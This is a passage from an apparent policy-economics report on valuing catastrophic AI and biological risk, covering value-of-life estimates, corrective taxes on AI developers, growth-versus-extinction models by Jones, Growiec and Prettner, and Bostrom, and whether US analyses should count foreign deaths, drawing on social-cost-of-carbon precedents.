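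Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply the same method to engineered diseases. They estimate that it would cost $250 billion to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that they would lower the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent of its initial level, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everyone would design it to defeat medical defences. Their formula is:

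cost per life-year = cost ÷ (expected extinctions in a century × life-years lost × share of the risk removed)

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" has no good estimate of the probability that a biological catastrophe would cause human extinction, so it uses three approaches. The first is an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answers for extinction by 2100 were 0.05 per cent from a natural pandemic and 2 per cent from an engineered one. The second starts from the chance that laboratory research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic, then assumes that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction. The third extends the pattern of past wars and terrorist attacks, in which larger death tolls are rarer, to events that kill more than 5 billion people. The second and third approaches give much lower probabilities than the survey's figure for engineered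 pandemics.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then repeat the calculation with a discount rate of up to 5 per cent, which gives a life-year a century from now less than 1 per cent of the weight of one today. The table compares the results with the asteroid estimate and with the cost per life-year implied by Shulman and Thornley's conservative inputs:

| Cost per life-year saved | With all future people | With few or no future people |
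|---|---|---|
| Matheny, asteroid defence | $2.50 | about $100,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, Americans only | not calculated | about $97,000 |

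The biosecurity programme passes easily on every estimate if all future people are counted. Otherwise, it meets the $100,000 threshold only if the survey's probabilities are about right. It would also pass on the estimate based on past wars and attacks if a year of life were valued at $611,000, the figure HHS derives. But that is an American value, and most of the people the programme would save are much poorer.

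*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* reports a calculation that leaves out people not yet born. It assumes that $1 billion a year would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, and gives an average cost of $9,200 per life-year. This result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent risk. The highest probability in the laboratory estimate is 125 times lower, which by the same reasoning gives a cost of more than $1 million per life-year.

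Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting future people, largely because they start from a much higher risk than Matheny did. An asteroid has about a 1 in 10 million chance of ending humanity in the next decade, while Ord's estimates imply a chance of about 1 in 100 for an AI catastrophe. If the AI risk were as low as the asteroid risk, eliminating it for the decade would save only 34 American lives in expectation, and the $10 billion of AI work could pass only by counting future generations.

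## Subtracting the lives and income that AI may add

Shulman and Thornley compare the cost of safety work with the deaths it prevents. Slowing AI down also delays any cures and higher incomes that AI would bring. In the running case, the developer could remove the added risk by waiting three months, which would cost it $5 billion. If the system would have sped up medical research, some patients would die because of the delay, and the $5 billion does not include those deaths.

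### Gross and net damage

The gross damage of a decision is the harm it does, and the net damage is that harm minus the benefits. A government deciding whether to allow, delay or stop an AI system needs the net figure, counting benefits to everyone, including the developer. A corrective tax starts from only the harm to others, because the developer already takes its own profits into account and deducting them from the tax would count them twice.

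Benefits that the developer cannot charge for do lower the tax. For example, the developer might publish a method that other laboratories use for free. Its system might also protect people who never paid for it, by helping to contain an epidemic or by making another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, less likely.

It is less clear whether to subtract customers' gains. Suppose the release in the running case leads to a drug that prevents 5,000 American deaths, worth $50 billion at $10 million each, and the developer earns $20 billion from it. Economists would not normally call the other $30 billion an external benefit, since it goes to people who chose to buy the drug. But the developer must either release or not, and it ignores that $30 billion when it decides. The tax that leads to the right choice is therefore $310 billion instead of $340 billion. A developer that went ahead and paid this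 tax would lose $290 billion, which equals the net damage to Americans.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the net test to two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work. A planner maximizing the total outcome counts the loss from a catastrophe twice, because both rivals suffer it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and each rival would lose $900 billion, a successful launch must bring in at least $200 billion to justify the risk, ignoring development costs. A rival that counted only its own loss would need just $100 billion. Neither figure includes losses to anyone outside the race.

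### How long to accept a yearly risk for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and the probability of extinction is δ per year. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant.

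One more year of AI costs δ × v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. It gains g. Society should therefore continue until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

For the average American, v(c) is now about 6. If another year of AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the growth adds, so the year is worth having. v(c) rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when v(c) reaches 10. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and chose 10 per cent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

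| Growth of 10% a year | Years of AI at 1% risk | Consumption afterwards, today = 1 | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma of 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| Gamma of 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| Gamma of 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With gamma at 1, v(c) rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the yearly risks add up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. With gamma at 2, v(c) reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the first year brings a loss worth 12 per cent of consumption and a gain of 10 per cent, so society should stop at once whatever gamma is.

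The starting value of 6 matters as much as gamma. If it were nearly 11, the ratio that HHS's discounting gives, even a 1 per cent risk would be too high, and the best choice in every row would be zero years. People with less money have more reason to accept the risk, and most of the world's people consume less than half as much as the average American. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept even the 2 per cent risk for a while.

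Jones's rule does not depend on the size of the population or the discount rate. Everyone who would lose their life to extinction, including people born later, would otherwise enjoy the extra income, so changing the population or the discount rate changes the loss and the gain by the same proportion.

### Why even infinite income is worth little

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, when society adopts the AI, and consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for growth of 10 per cent, and then for a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

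With gamma at 2, a year of life at today's income has a utility of 6, and no income can raise it above 7. If incomes would otherwise stay flat, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. But after discounting, ordinary growth will deliver half of the gain from 6 to 7 anyway, so the limit is one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent justifies a risk of 4.9 per cent, which is not much lower.

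If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses a gamma above 1.

### When AI also prevents deaths

An AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent would probably improve medicine too. Jones considers one that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting:

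| | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma of 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Gamma of 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Gamma of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk far more than infinite income does. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Both change how long people live, so the falling value of extra income does not affect the comparison. After discounting, longer lives make the future worth a third more. A 25 per cent risk of losing that future cancels the gain, and higher income accounts for the rest of the cutoff.

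In the running case, an advance that halved the death rate would prevent about 4,700 American deaths a day, matching the 34,000 expected deaths in a little over a week. If waiting three months delayed that advance by three months, 425,000 people would die to save an expected 34,000. But this assumes that a single release brings the whole advance forward by three months. If the release brings it forward by only a day, waiting is still right, because the delay would lead to only about 4,700 deaths.

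To justify the risk through higher income, a release would have to bring the gains forward by more time. In Jones's second model with gamma at 2, it would have to bring 10 per cent growth forward by about 19 days, or by two months if AI raised growth only from 2 to 3 per cent.

The medical comparison is too generous to AI in one respect, because Jones assumes that people of every age are equally likely to die, when most people who die are old. If patients who were saved gained ten years of life on average, and victims of extinction lost forty, the release would have to bring the medical advance forward by about a month instead of a week.

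Jones also tries giving the future more weight. Without the medical gains, this lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite income from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with gamma at 2, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. With the medical gains, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, partly because the population grows when fewer people die and the birth rate stays the same. If the number of births is fixed instead and the future is not discounted, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

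### When it is better not to build the technology

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* considers several ways in which AI could cause extinction, some of them long after people have handed over control. They start with four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work better than people arrives (p1), that it takes over the main decisions (p2), that its aims conflict with human welfare (p3), and that an AI with good aims later goes wrong and cannot be corrected (p4). The total probability of doom is

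p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If each of the four probabilities is 50 per cent, the total is 19 per cent. Humanity survives if the technology never arrives or never takes over, but the economy then grows more slowly. In the best case, a well-behaved AI runs the economy and growth reaches 30 per cent a year.

In their main calculations, gamma is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 per cent. A planner should then build the technology only under these conditions:

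| How extinction might happen | When to build |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the takeover | if the risk is below 0.28% |
| With certainty, at a known later date | if that date is at least 196 years away |
| After 50 years, because nobody can correct the AI | if the risk is below 1.2%, given a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction |
| At any time, with a risk that keeps rising as consumption grows | never |

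The limit for immediate extinction falls from 45 per cent with gamma at 1 to about 1 in 87,000 with gamma at 2. This drop is much larger than in Jones's work, mainly because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, as if someone could live on roughly a dollar a year. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The case against building the technology at a risk of 1 per cent therefore depends on a value of life far above any official estimate.

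With gamma at 1, their model values a year of life at about 11 years of consumption, which is much more reasonable. They use this version to calculate willingness to pay, assuming AI development cannot be stopped. At the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, and 92 per cent to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover. The first sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would make up the loss in seven years, though it would be unaffordable at today's growth rates.

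Growiec and Prettner add that even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption. That calculation assumes the takeover happens and sets p3 and p4 at 1 per cent each, so the risk is about 2 per cent. But they list LeCun's own estimate as less than 0.01 per cent, 200 times lower.

Their numbers also leave out the medical benefits AI might bring. They acknowledge that AI might lower other extinction risks, but consider those small beside the risk from AI itself. Disease and old age are not small risks, however, and the benefit of curing them is what changed Jones's answer.

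They do note that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so people may reasonably fear extinction more. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models the two risks separately. Jones concedes that this greater fear of extinction could lower his cutoffs.

### Growth that raises risk and pays for safety

All these comparisons assume that a society without AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. If any dangerous technology already exists, halting progress is also risky. Faster progress can lower the total risk by producing technical solutions sooner. It also makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety, for the same reason that v(c) rises with income. The yearly risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

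The effect of faster growth on total risk depends on the kind of risk. A state risk lasts for as long as society remains in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons without good safeguards. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, getting through the period in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total from about 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. A transition risk comes from taking a new step, such as switching on an untested system. Taking the same steps sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. But speed adds to the danger if doing twice as many experiments in a year more than doubles the yearly risk. The safest growth rate then has an upper limit, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

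This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weaker one for building advanced AI quickly. The risk in the running case is a transition risk, and three months of tests would lower it without stopping growth elsewhere in the economy. The argument also depends on wealth leading to safety spending. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the research, objected that even rich countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. Aschenbrenner conceded in the original version that a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

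### Superintelligence and people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the estimate most favourable to AI. Bostrom, a philosopher, takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could cure most of what kills them.

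Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. A discount rate of 3 per cent lowers the limit from 97 to 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future.

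The choice need not be between launching now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay in Bostrom's model. The formula in his appendix gives these waiting times, without discounting:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
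| 5% | launch at once | launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is often pointless if progress on safety is very slow, while very fast progress means only a short wait is needed. Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion, since most people would be reluctant to bet their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. These factors change the waiting times but don't usually make them very long.

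He expects safety research to advance fastest once the finished system is available to study, so he advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable ones. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become permanent, and says his models do not support any particular policy on their own.

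In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. A commenter on a forum version of the paper expected people to quote it in support of speeding up AI, although the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethics, so it is worth working out what that part implies.

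Using averages causes another difficulty. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would then pass the simple test, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models reduce this problem by making extra years less valuable to people who already have many, but they still don't address whether anyone may impose such a gamble on people who refuse it.

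### How future people change the answer

Bostrom left out people not yet born, and the 97 per cent limit depends on that choice. Suppose that extinction would also prevent F years of future life for each person now alive, and that those years would be equally good with or without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk is then

1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F)

Adding one future generation whose members each live 80 years lowers the limit only to 92 per cent. Matheny's future, with a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, contains nearly 2 million years of life for each person now alive and lowers the limit to 0.07 per cent. The limit would be higher if superintelligence also lengthened later people's lives or protected humanity from other dangers.

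*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity. Binder was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

Counting future people has an even larger effect on how long a delay is worthwhile. On Bostrom's assumptions, if only people now alive count, it is worth postponing superintelligence by at most a day and a half to remove the running case's 1-in-10,000 risk. Including the future people Matheny counts raises that limit to about six years.

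## Counting deaths at home or worldwide

If an AI system built in California killed everyone, about 96 per cent of the dead would be from outside the United States. A US treasury official who wants to charge the developer for that risk, or to set a budget for reducing it, has to decide whose deaths to count. Economists call this the question of standing.

### Three totals for the running case

The official could count citizens, residents or everyone. The choice between citizens and residents matters little. The 340 million people in the running case are US residents, and roughly 23 million of them are not citizens. Leaving them out lowers the expected damage from $340 billion to about $317 billion. Adding the perhaps 5 million citizens who live abroad raises it to about $322 billion.

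Counting everyone makes a much larger difference, but its size depends on the value given to a foreign death. At the American value of $10 million, the 820,000 expected deaths come to $8.2 trillion. Because people in poorer countries would pay less for safety, the official could instead scale the value to each country's income:

VSL in a country = $10 million × (its income per person ÷ US income per person)^e

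With an income elasticity e of 1, the world total is about $1.3 trillion. These are rough figures based on GDP in 2025 at market exchange rates:

| | Share of world population | Value per expected death | Expected damage | Share of total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | $10 million | $340 billion | 26% |
| European Union | 5% | $5.2 million | $235 billion | 18% |
| China | 17% | $1.5 million | $215 billion | 17% |
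| India | 18% | $310,000 | $46 billion | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16% | $170,000 | $22 billion | 2% |
| World | 100% | $1.6 million on average | $1.3 trillion | 100% |

The United States has 4 per cent of the world's people but would suffer about a quarter of the dollar damage from human extinction. Extinction kills the same fraction of every country's population, so a country's damage is proportional to its population multiplied by the value it places on each death. If that value is proportional to income per person, the country's damage is proportional to its GDP, and the United States produces about a quarter of world GDP.

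The result depends on how the official measures income. Using exchange rates that adjust for lower prices in poor countries cuts the American share to about 15 per cent and raises the world total to $2.3 trillion. The elasticity matters even more for the poorest people. An elasticity of 0.4 would raise the Indian value to $2.5 million, while 1.5 would lower it to about $56,000.

In the running case, waiting three months costs the developer $5 billion. If the delay postpones no other benefits, it is worthwhile under all three ways of counting the deaths. But if the release added only 1 in a million to the probability of extinction, the domestic damage would be $3.4 billion, too little to justify waiting. The worldwide damage would still justify it, at $13 billion using income-scaled values or $82 billion using the American value.

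### What happens if every country counts only its own dead

Kotchen (2018), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, uses a simple game to show why separate national calculations produce too little precaution. He wrote it for carbon dioxide, but the reasoning applies to other harms that cross borders. Each country gains B(x) from its own emissions x, and every tonne emitted anywhere does damage a in that country. A country that considers only itself keeps emitting until the gain from one more tonne equals its own damage:

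B′(x) = a

All the countries together do best if each one stops earlier, at the point where the gain equals the damage to everyone:

B′(x) = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

An example with invented numbers shows how this would work for AI. Four countries of equal size each have one developer. Each month of safety testing by any developer lowers the worldwide risk by an amount worth $10 billion to each country. A developer's first month of testing costs its country $5 billion, the second costs $10 billion, the third $15 billion, and so on. A country that counts only its own benefit stops testing after two months, because the third month would cost more than $10 billion. If the country counted all four countries' benefits, it would test for eight months.

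| | Each country counts its own benefit | Each country counts everyone's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by each developer | 2 months | 8 months |
| Benefit to each country from all testing | $80 billion | $320 billion |
| Cost to each country | $15 billion | $180 billion |
| Net gain to each country | $65 billion | $140 billion |

Every country is better off if they all test for eight months, but each has a reason to test less. If one country cuts its testing to two months while the others stay at eight, its net gain rises to $245 billion. The shortfall in testing also grows with the number of countries. With ten equal countries, each would do only a tenth of the testing that is best for all of them.

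National taxes based on domestic deaths have the same weakness. If a British developer made the release in the running case, a charge for British deaths at the official British value would be about $21 billion, a sixteenth of the American charge. In Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 people, the charge would be about $700 million even at $10 million per death. A developer could avoid most of the tax by moving to a small country, without reducing the danger to the world.

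### The precedent of carbon dioxide

US agencies have faced the same choice over the social cost of carbon, the discounted harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 a working group from several agencies decided to count harm worldwide. Its central estimate was about $40 a tonne in the years up to 2016. Kotchen attributes $4.24 of that to harm to the United States.

*Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* (Gayer and Viscusi, 2016) reports that the working group had two estimates of the American share. The first, 7 to 10 per cent, came from a model of the climate and the economy. The second, 23 per cent, was simply the American share of world GDP. The same shortcut gives the United States about a quarter of the damage from extinction.

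In 2017 the first Trump administration began counting only domestic harm in the social cost of carbon, and the Biden administration went back to counting harm worldwide. *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Shimberg, 2023) describes EPA's later estimate of $190 a tonne, up from $51, as the first official estimate to include deaths from climate change. EPA valued those deaths by adjusting the American value of a statistical life (VSL) in proportion to each country's income (an elasticity of 1).

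| Period | Official value per tonne | Harm counted | Domestic part, at 7 to 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | about $40 | worldwide | $3 to $9 |
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7, depending on the discount rate | domestic | – |
| Biden administration, from 2021 | $51 | worldwide | $4 to $12 |
| EPA, from 2023 | $190 | worldwide | $13 to $44 |
| Since May 2025 | none | – | – |

This choice could change whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. EPA estimated that its 2014 proposal to limit carbon dioxide from power plants would bring $30 billion of climate benefits in 2030, at a cost of $7.3 billion. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that only $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion of those benefits would go to Americans, less than the cost. The proposal could still pass on a domestic count, but only because it would also reduce other air pollution.

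The US Forest Service also reached different conclusions depending on whose harm it counted in a 2015 draft study of new coal mines on federal land. It found the mines acceptable if it counted only harm to Americans, but doing nothing might be better if it counted harm to everyone. The draft proposed allowing the mines.

### The case for counting only Americans

Gayer and Viscusi argue that American law mostly supports counting only domestic benefits. The Clean Air Act aims to protect "the Nation's air resources", and a 1993 executive order that still guides regulatory analysis says the system should work for the American people. Among regulatory analyses before the carbon rules, Gayer and Viscusi found only one that counted foreign benefits, a 1980 study of uranium milling that included the health of Canadians and Mexicans. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, researchers estimated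 losses to Americans but not to Canadians or Japanese.

These precedents don't settle the question for AI. Congress has not passed a law that charges developers for catastrophic risk. If it passes one, it can specify whose deaths count.

Gayer and Viscusi also argue that governments should add up benefits across the population that bears the cost. When a US state cleans up a river, states downstream benefit too, and the federal government can give the first state a grant to do more. No world government pays the United States to protect foreigners. This is a good reason for American taxpayers to limit a safety budget to what they would pay, but a weaker reason to leave foreign deaths out of a corrective tax, because the developer pays the tax and some of its shareholders and customers are foreign. A tax based on domestic deaths alone would also leave out most of the harm done to others.

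Consent can support counting deaths only at home or counting them worldwide. Americans can vote against a government that spends their money on foreigners, and Gayer and Viscusi warn that worldwide counting in every policy would move resources in ways that the voters who pay for it do not want. But foreigners have no vote on whether an American government allows a dangerous release. Paying to protect them from a danger that someone else created is generous, whereas not putting them in danger is an ordinary duty that even strangers owe each other.

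A domestic count can still include foreign deaths to the extent that Americans care about them. Gayer and Viscusi accept this in principle but say it justifies counting only a fraction of the full value of a foreign death, because people spend far more on themselves than they give to charity. Even a small fraction matters for extinction, because the running case has 786,000 expected deaths abroad and only 34,000 at home. If Americans valued a foreign death at just over 4 per cent of an American one, counting foreign deaths would double the total to $680 billion.

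They also insist that anyone who counts foreign benefits must count foreign costs. For AI, those costs include the deaths of patients abroad who would die waiting for a delayed medical advance. If the gains from AI were spread as evenly as the deaths, counting everyone would multiply both by the same factor and the decision would not change. Counting everyone makes a difference because the profits go mostly to the countries where the developers are based, while the risk falls on every country equally.

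### Whether counting foreigners pays for itself

In *Think Global*, Howard and Schwartz argue that a worldwide count serves American interests because it encourages other countries to do the same. They estimate that foreign climate policies saved the United States at least $60 billion to $231 billion over five years, and that policies already in force could save it more than $2 trillion over the following fifteen years. Most countries with a carbon price set it above their own share of the harm from emissions. Howard and Schwartz add that damage abroad can reach Americans through trade, disease, migration and war.

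Their figures show that the United States gains when other countries cut emissions, but they don't show that the American method of counting caused those cuts. Sweden, which has the highest carbon tax in their comparison, introduced it in 1991, long before the United States had an official social cost of carbon. An opinion article in The Hill argues that analysts should count foreign cuts only if an American action can be expected to cause them and treaties make them binding.

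Kotchen's model gives the size of response that would be needed. Suppose other countries cut g tonnes for each tonne that the United States cuts. The value that serves American interests is then

domestic harm × (1 + g)

This equals the worldwide harm only if g is the ratio of foreign to domestic harm. With Kotchen's carbon figures, each tonne cut in America would have to lead to cuts of 8.4 tonnes elsewhere. For AI extinction, the ratio is 2.8 if the value of each death is scaled by income and 23 if every death is valued at $10 million.

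Other countries may not have that much AI risk to remove. Most of the leading developers are American, and most of the others are Chinese. Suppose American developers create 70 per cent of the risk and Chinese developers create the rest. If the United States removed its entire share and China responded by removing its own, g would be only 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Reciprocity would raise the value for the running case from $340 billion to about $490 billion, far below $1.3 trillion. If China instead sped up in response and added half a unit of risk for every unit the United States removed, the value would fall to $170 billion.

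Because few countries host frontier AI developers, an agreement between them is easier to negotiate and monitor. If the United States and China each counted the other's deaths as well as their own, both would value the running case's damage at about $555 billion, using income-scaled values. That is 43 per cent of the world total, though the two countries have 21 per cent of the world's people. The remaining countries have few or no frontier developers to restrain, so they would have to offer something else in return, such as money, access to their markets, or the chips and chip-making machines that AI companies need.

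They might also ask for too much. In Kotchen's model, a country that would suffer badly from climate change but could cut its own emissions cheaply prefers a carbon price above the worldwide harm from each ton of emissions, because others would pay most of the cost. Similarly, a country without AI developers could want stricter rules than would be best for the world, unless it expected to lose a lot from a delay in AI's benefits.

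Cooperation can also last without a treaty if countries deal with one another repeatedly and stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. In the four-country example, a country that cheats gains $105 billion once, then loses $75 billion in every later round. It should keep its promise only if it values the next round at least 58 per cent as much as the present one, after allowing for the chance that there won't be a next round. Climate negotiations can go on for decades, but a race to build a decisive AI system might be over after one or two rounds, so a country would have little to lose by cheating.

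Reciprocity is a reason for the United States to count some foreign deaths, especially as part of a deal with China, but it does not justify counting all of them. The main reason to count the rest is that the developer endangers those people.

### What the courts and the White House have decided

American courts have generally let agencies choose whether to count harm abroad. In 1991 a Canadian mining company complained that EPA had ignored foreign losses when it banned asbestos products. A federal appeals court ruled that EPA did not have to consider them. In 2016, in *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy*, another appeals court held that the department "acted reasonably" when it counted the worldwide climate benefits of efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. Howard and Schwartz had helped file a brief in that case supporting worldwide counting.

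Later cases were less consistent. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because the government had counted only domestic harm. In 2022 a judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration from using estimates of worldwide harm, but an appeals court allowed their use again and later dismissed the case because the states that sued had not shown that the estimates injured them.

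An agency that counts foreign deaths should check that the law behind each rule allows it. Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, found that agencies had adopted the worldwide carbon estimate with almost no analysis of this kind, which left their rules open to challenge. Ignoring foreign harm is also legally risky. Legal Planet's *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2018) said courts were unlikely to require worldwide counting, but EPA would need a convincing explanation for leaving out foreign effects.

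The White House budget office gives more specific instructions in Circular A-4. The 2003 edition tells agencies to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report any effects abroad separately. The 2023 edition let agencies include effects on foreigners in the main analysis in some cases, such as when doing so might persuade other countries to act or when effects abroad helped agencies estimate hard-to-measure effects on Americans.

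The 2003 instructions apply again now that the 2023 edition has been withdrawn. An agency that analysed the running case in late 2026 would put $340 billion in its main results. It could list the foreign deaths separately, at $960 billion with income-scaled values or $7.9 trillion with the American value.

For carbon dioxide, the government has gone further and stopped using any figure. In May 2025 the acting White House regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark, told agencies not to put a dollar value on climate damage unless a law plainly required it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). The government then claimed that ending greenhouse gas standards for vehicles would save Americans $1.3 trillion. McDonald found that this figure left out every benefit of the standards, including those to Americans (2026, *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory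 'Savings'*).

The reciprocity argument has also weakened in practice. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the United States withdrew from the main UN climate treaty in January 2026. Shulman and Thornley cite the Biden administration's social cost of carbon as a precedent for counting foreign lives in catastrophe policy, but that precedent no longer reflects government practice.

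### Whether a poorer person's death should count for less

Even if the official decides to count deaths worldwide, the total can be $1.3 trillion or $8.2 trillion, depending on how she values deaths in poorer countries. Several governments objected when a 1995 draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in poor countries far below deaths in rich ones.

Economists who favour income-scaled values point out that these values reflect what people would choose for themselves. At $310,000 per expected death, an average Indian would pay about $31 to remove the risk in the running case. The American value implies a payment of $1,000, more than a third of her yearly income. If her government taxed her that much to remove the risk, she would be worse off by her own judgement, because she would rather spend most of the money on food, housing or medicine.

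This argument is strong when the people protected also pay for the protection, but much weaker when an American developer puts an Indian woman at risk to earn a profit. If the developer gave her $31 and she agreed to the risk, it could claim to have left her no worse off. But the revenue from a US corrective tax would go to the US Treasury, not to her. American agencies also don't use a lower value for the deaths of poorer Americans.

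A single world value would treat all deaths alike. If that value is the average of the income-scaled values, $1.6 million, the total for extinction stays at $1.3 trillion, but the part for American deaths falls from $340 billion to $54 billion, less than a sixth of what Americans would pay for their own safety. Using $10 million for everyone avoids undervaluing American deaths in this way, but the $8.2 trillion total exceeds what the world would pay.

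Equity weights are a third option. They keep the income-scaled values but give more weight to a poor person's dollar, because an extra dollar does more for her:

weight = (reference income ÷ the person's income)^gamma

If gamma is 1 and the reference is American income, an Indian's dollar counts 32 times as much as an American's. This raises the value of an Indian's death from $310,000 to $10 million. Every other death also comes to $10 million, so the total is again $8.2 trillion.

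If the reference is average world income instead, each death is valued at $1.6 million and the total is $1.3 trillion. But a dollar of cost to an average American then counts as only 16 cents, so the comparison between costs and benefits is the same, provided the analyst applies the weights to both. The carbon working group rejected equity weights, arguing that costs also fall on poor countries. Gayer and Viscusi criticise this reasoning because the group's own analysis compared worldwide benefits with costs that fell only on Americans.

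The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 suggested a higher gamma, 1.4, for weighting gains and losses within the United States. Applied worldwide, it would have the strange result of valuing an Indian death at $40 million, four times as much as an American death. This is because, as income falls, the weight rises faster than the income-scaled value declines.

Deriving both the value and the weight from one utility formula would remove this mismatch, but Jones's formula gives implausible values at low levels of consumption. With gamma at 2, it assigns zero value to a year of life when consumption is one-seventh of the American level, or about $5,700 a year, and a negative value below that. More than half of the world's people probably live on less, and they do not think they would be better off dead. Jones chose the formula's constant to fit American lives, so it should not be used to value the lives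 of the world's poor.

For a corrective tax, it is best to value every death equally at $10 million, because the people at risk neither chose the danger nor receive the money. Income-scaled values are better for calculating each country's contribution to a shared safety budget.

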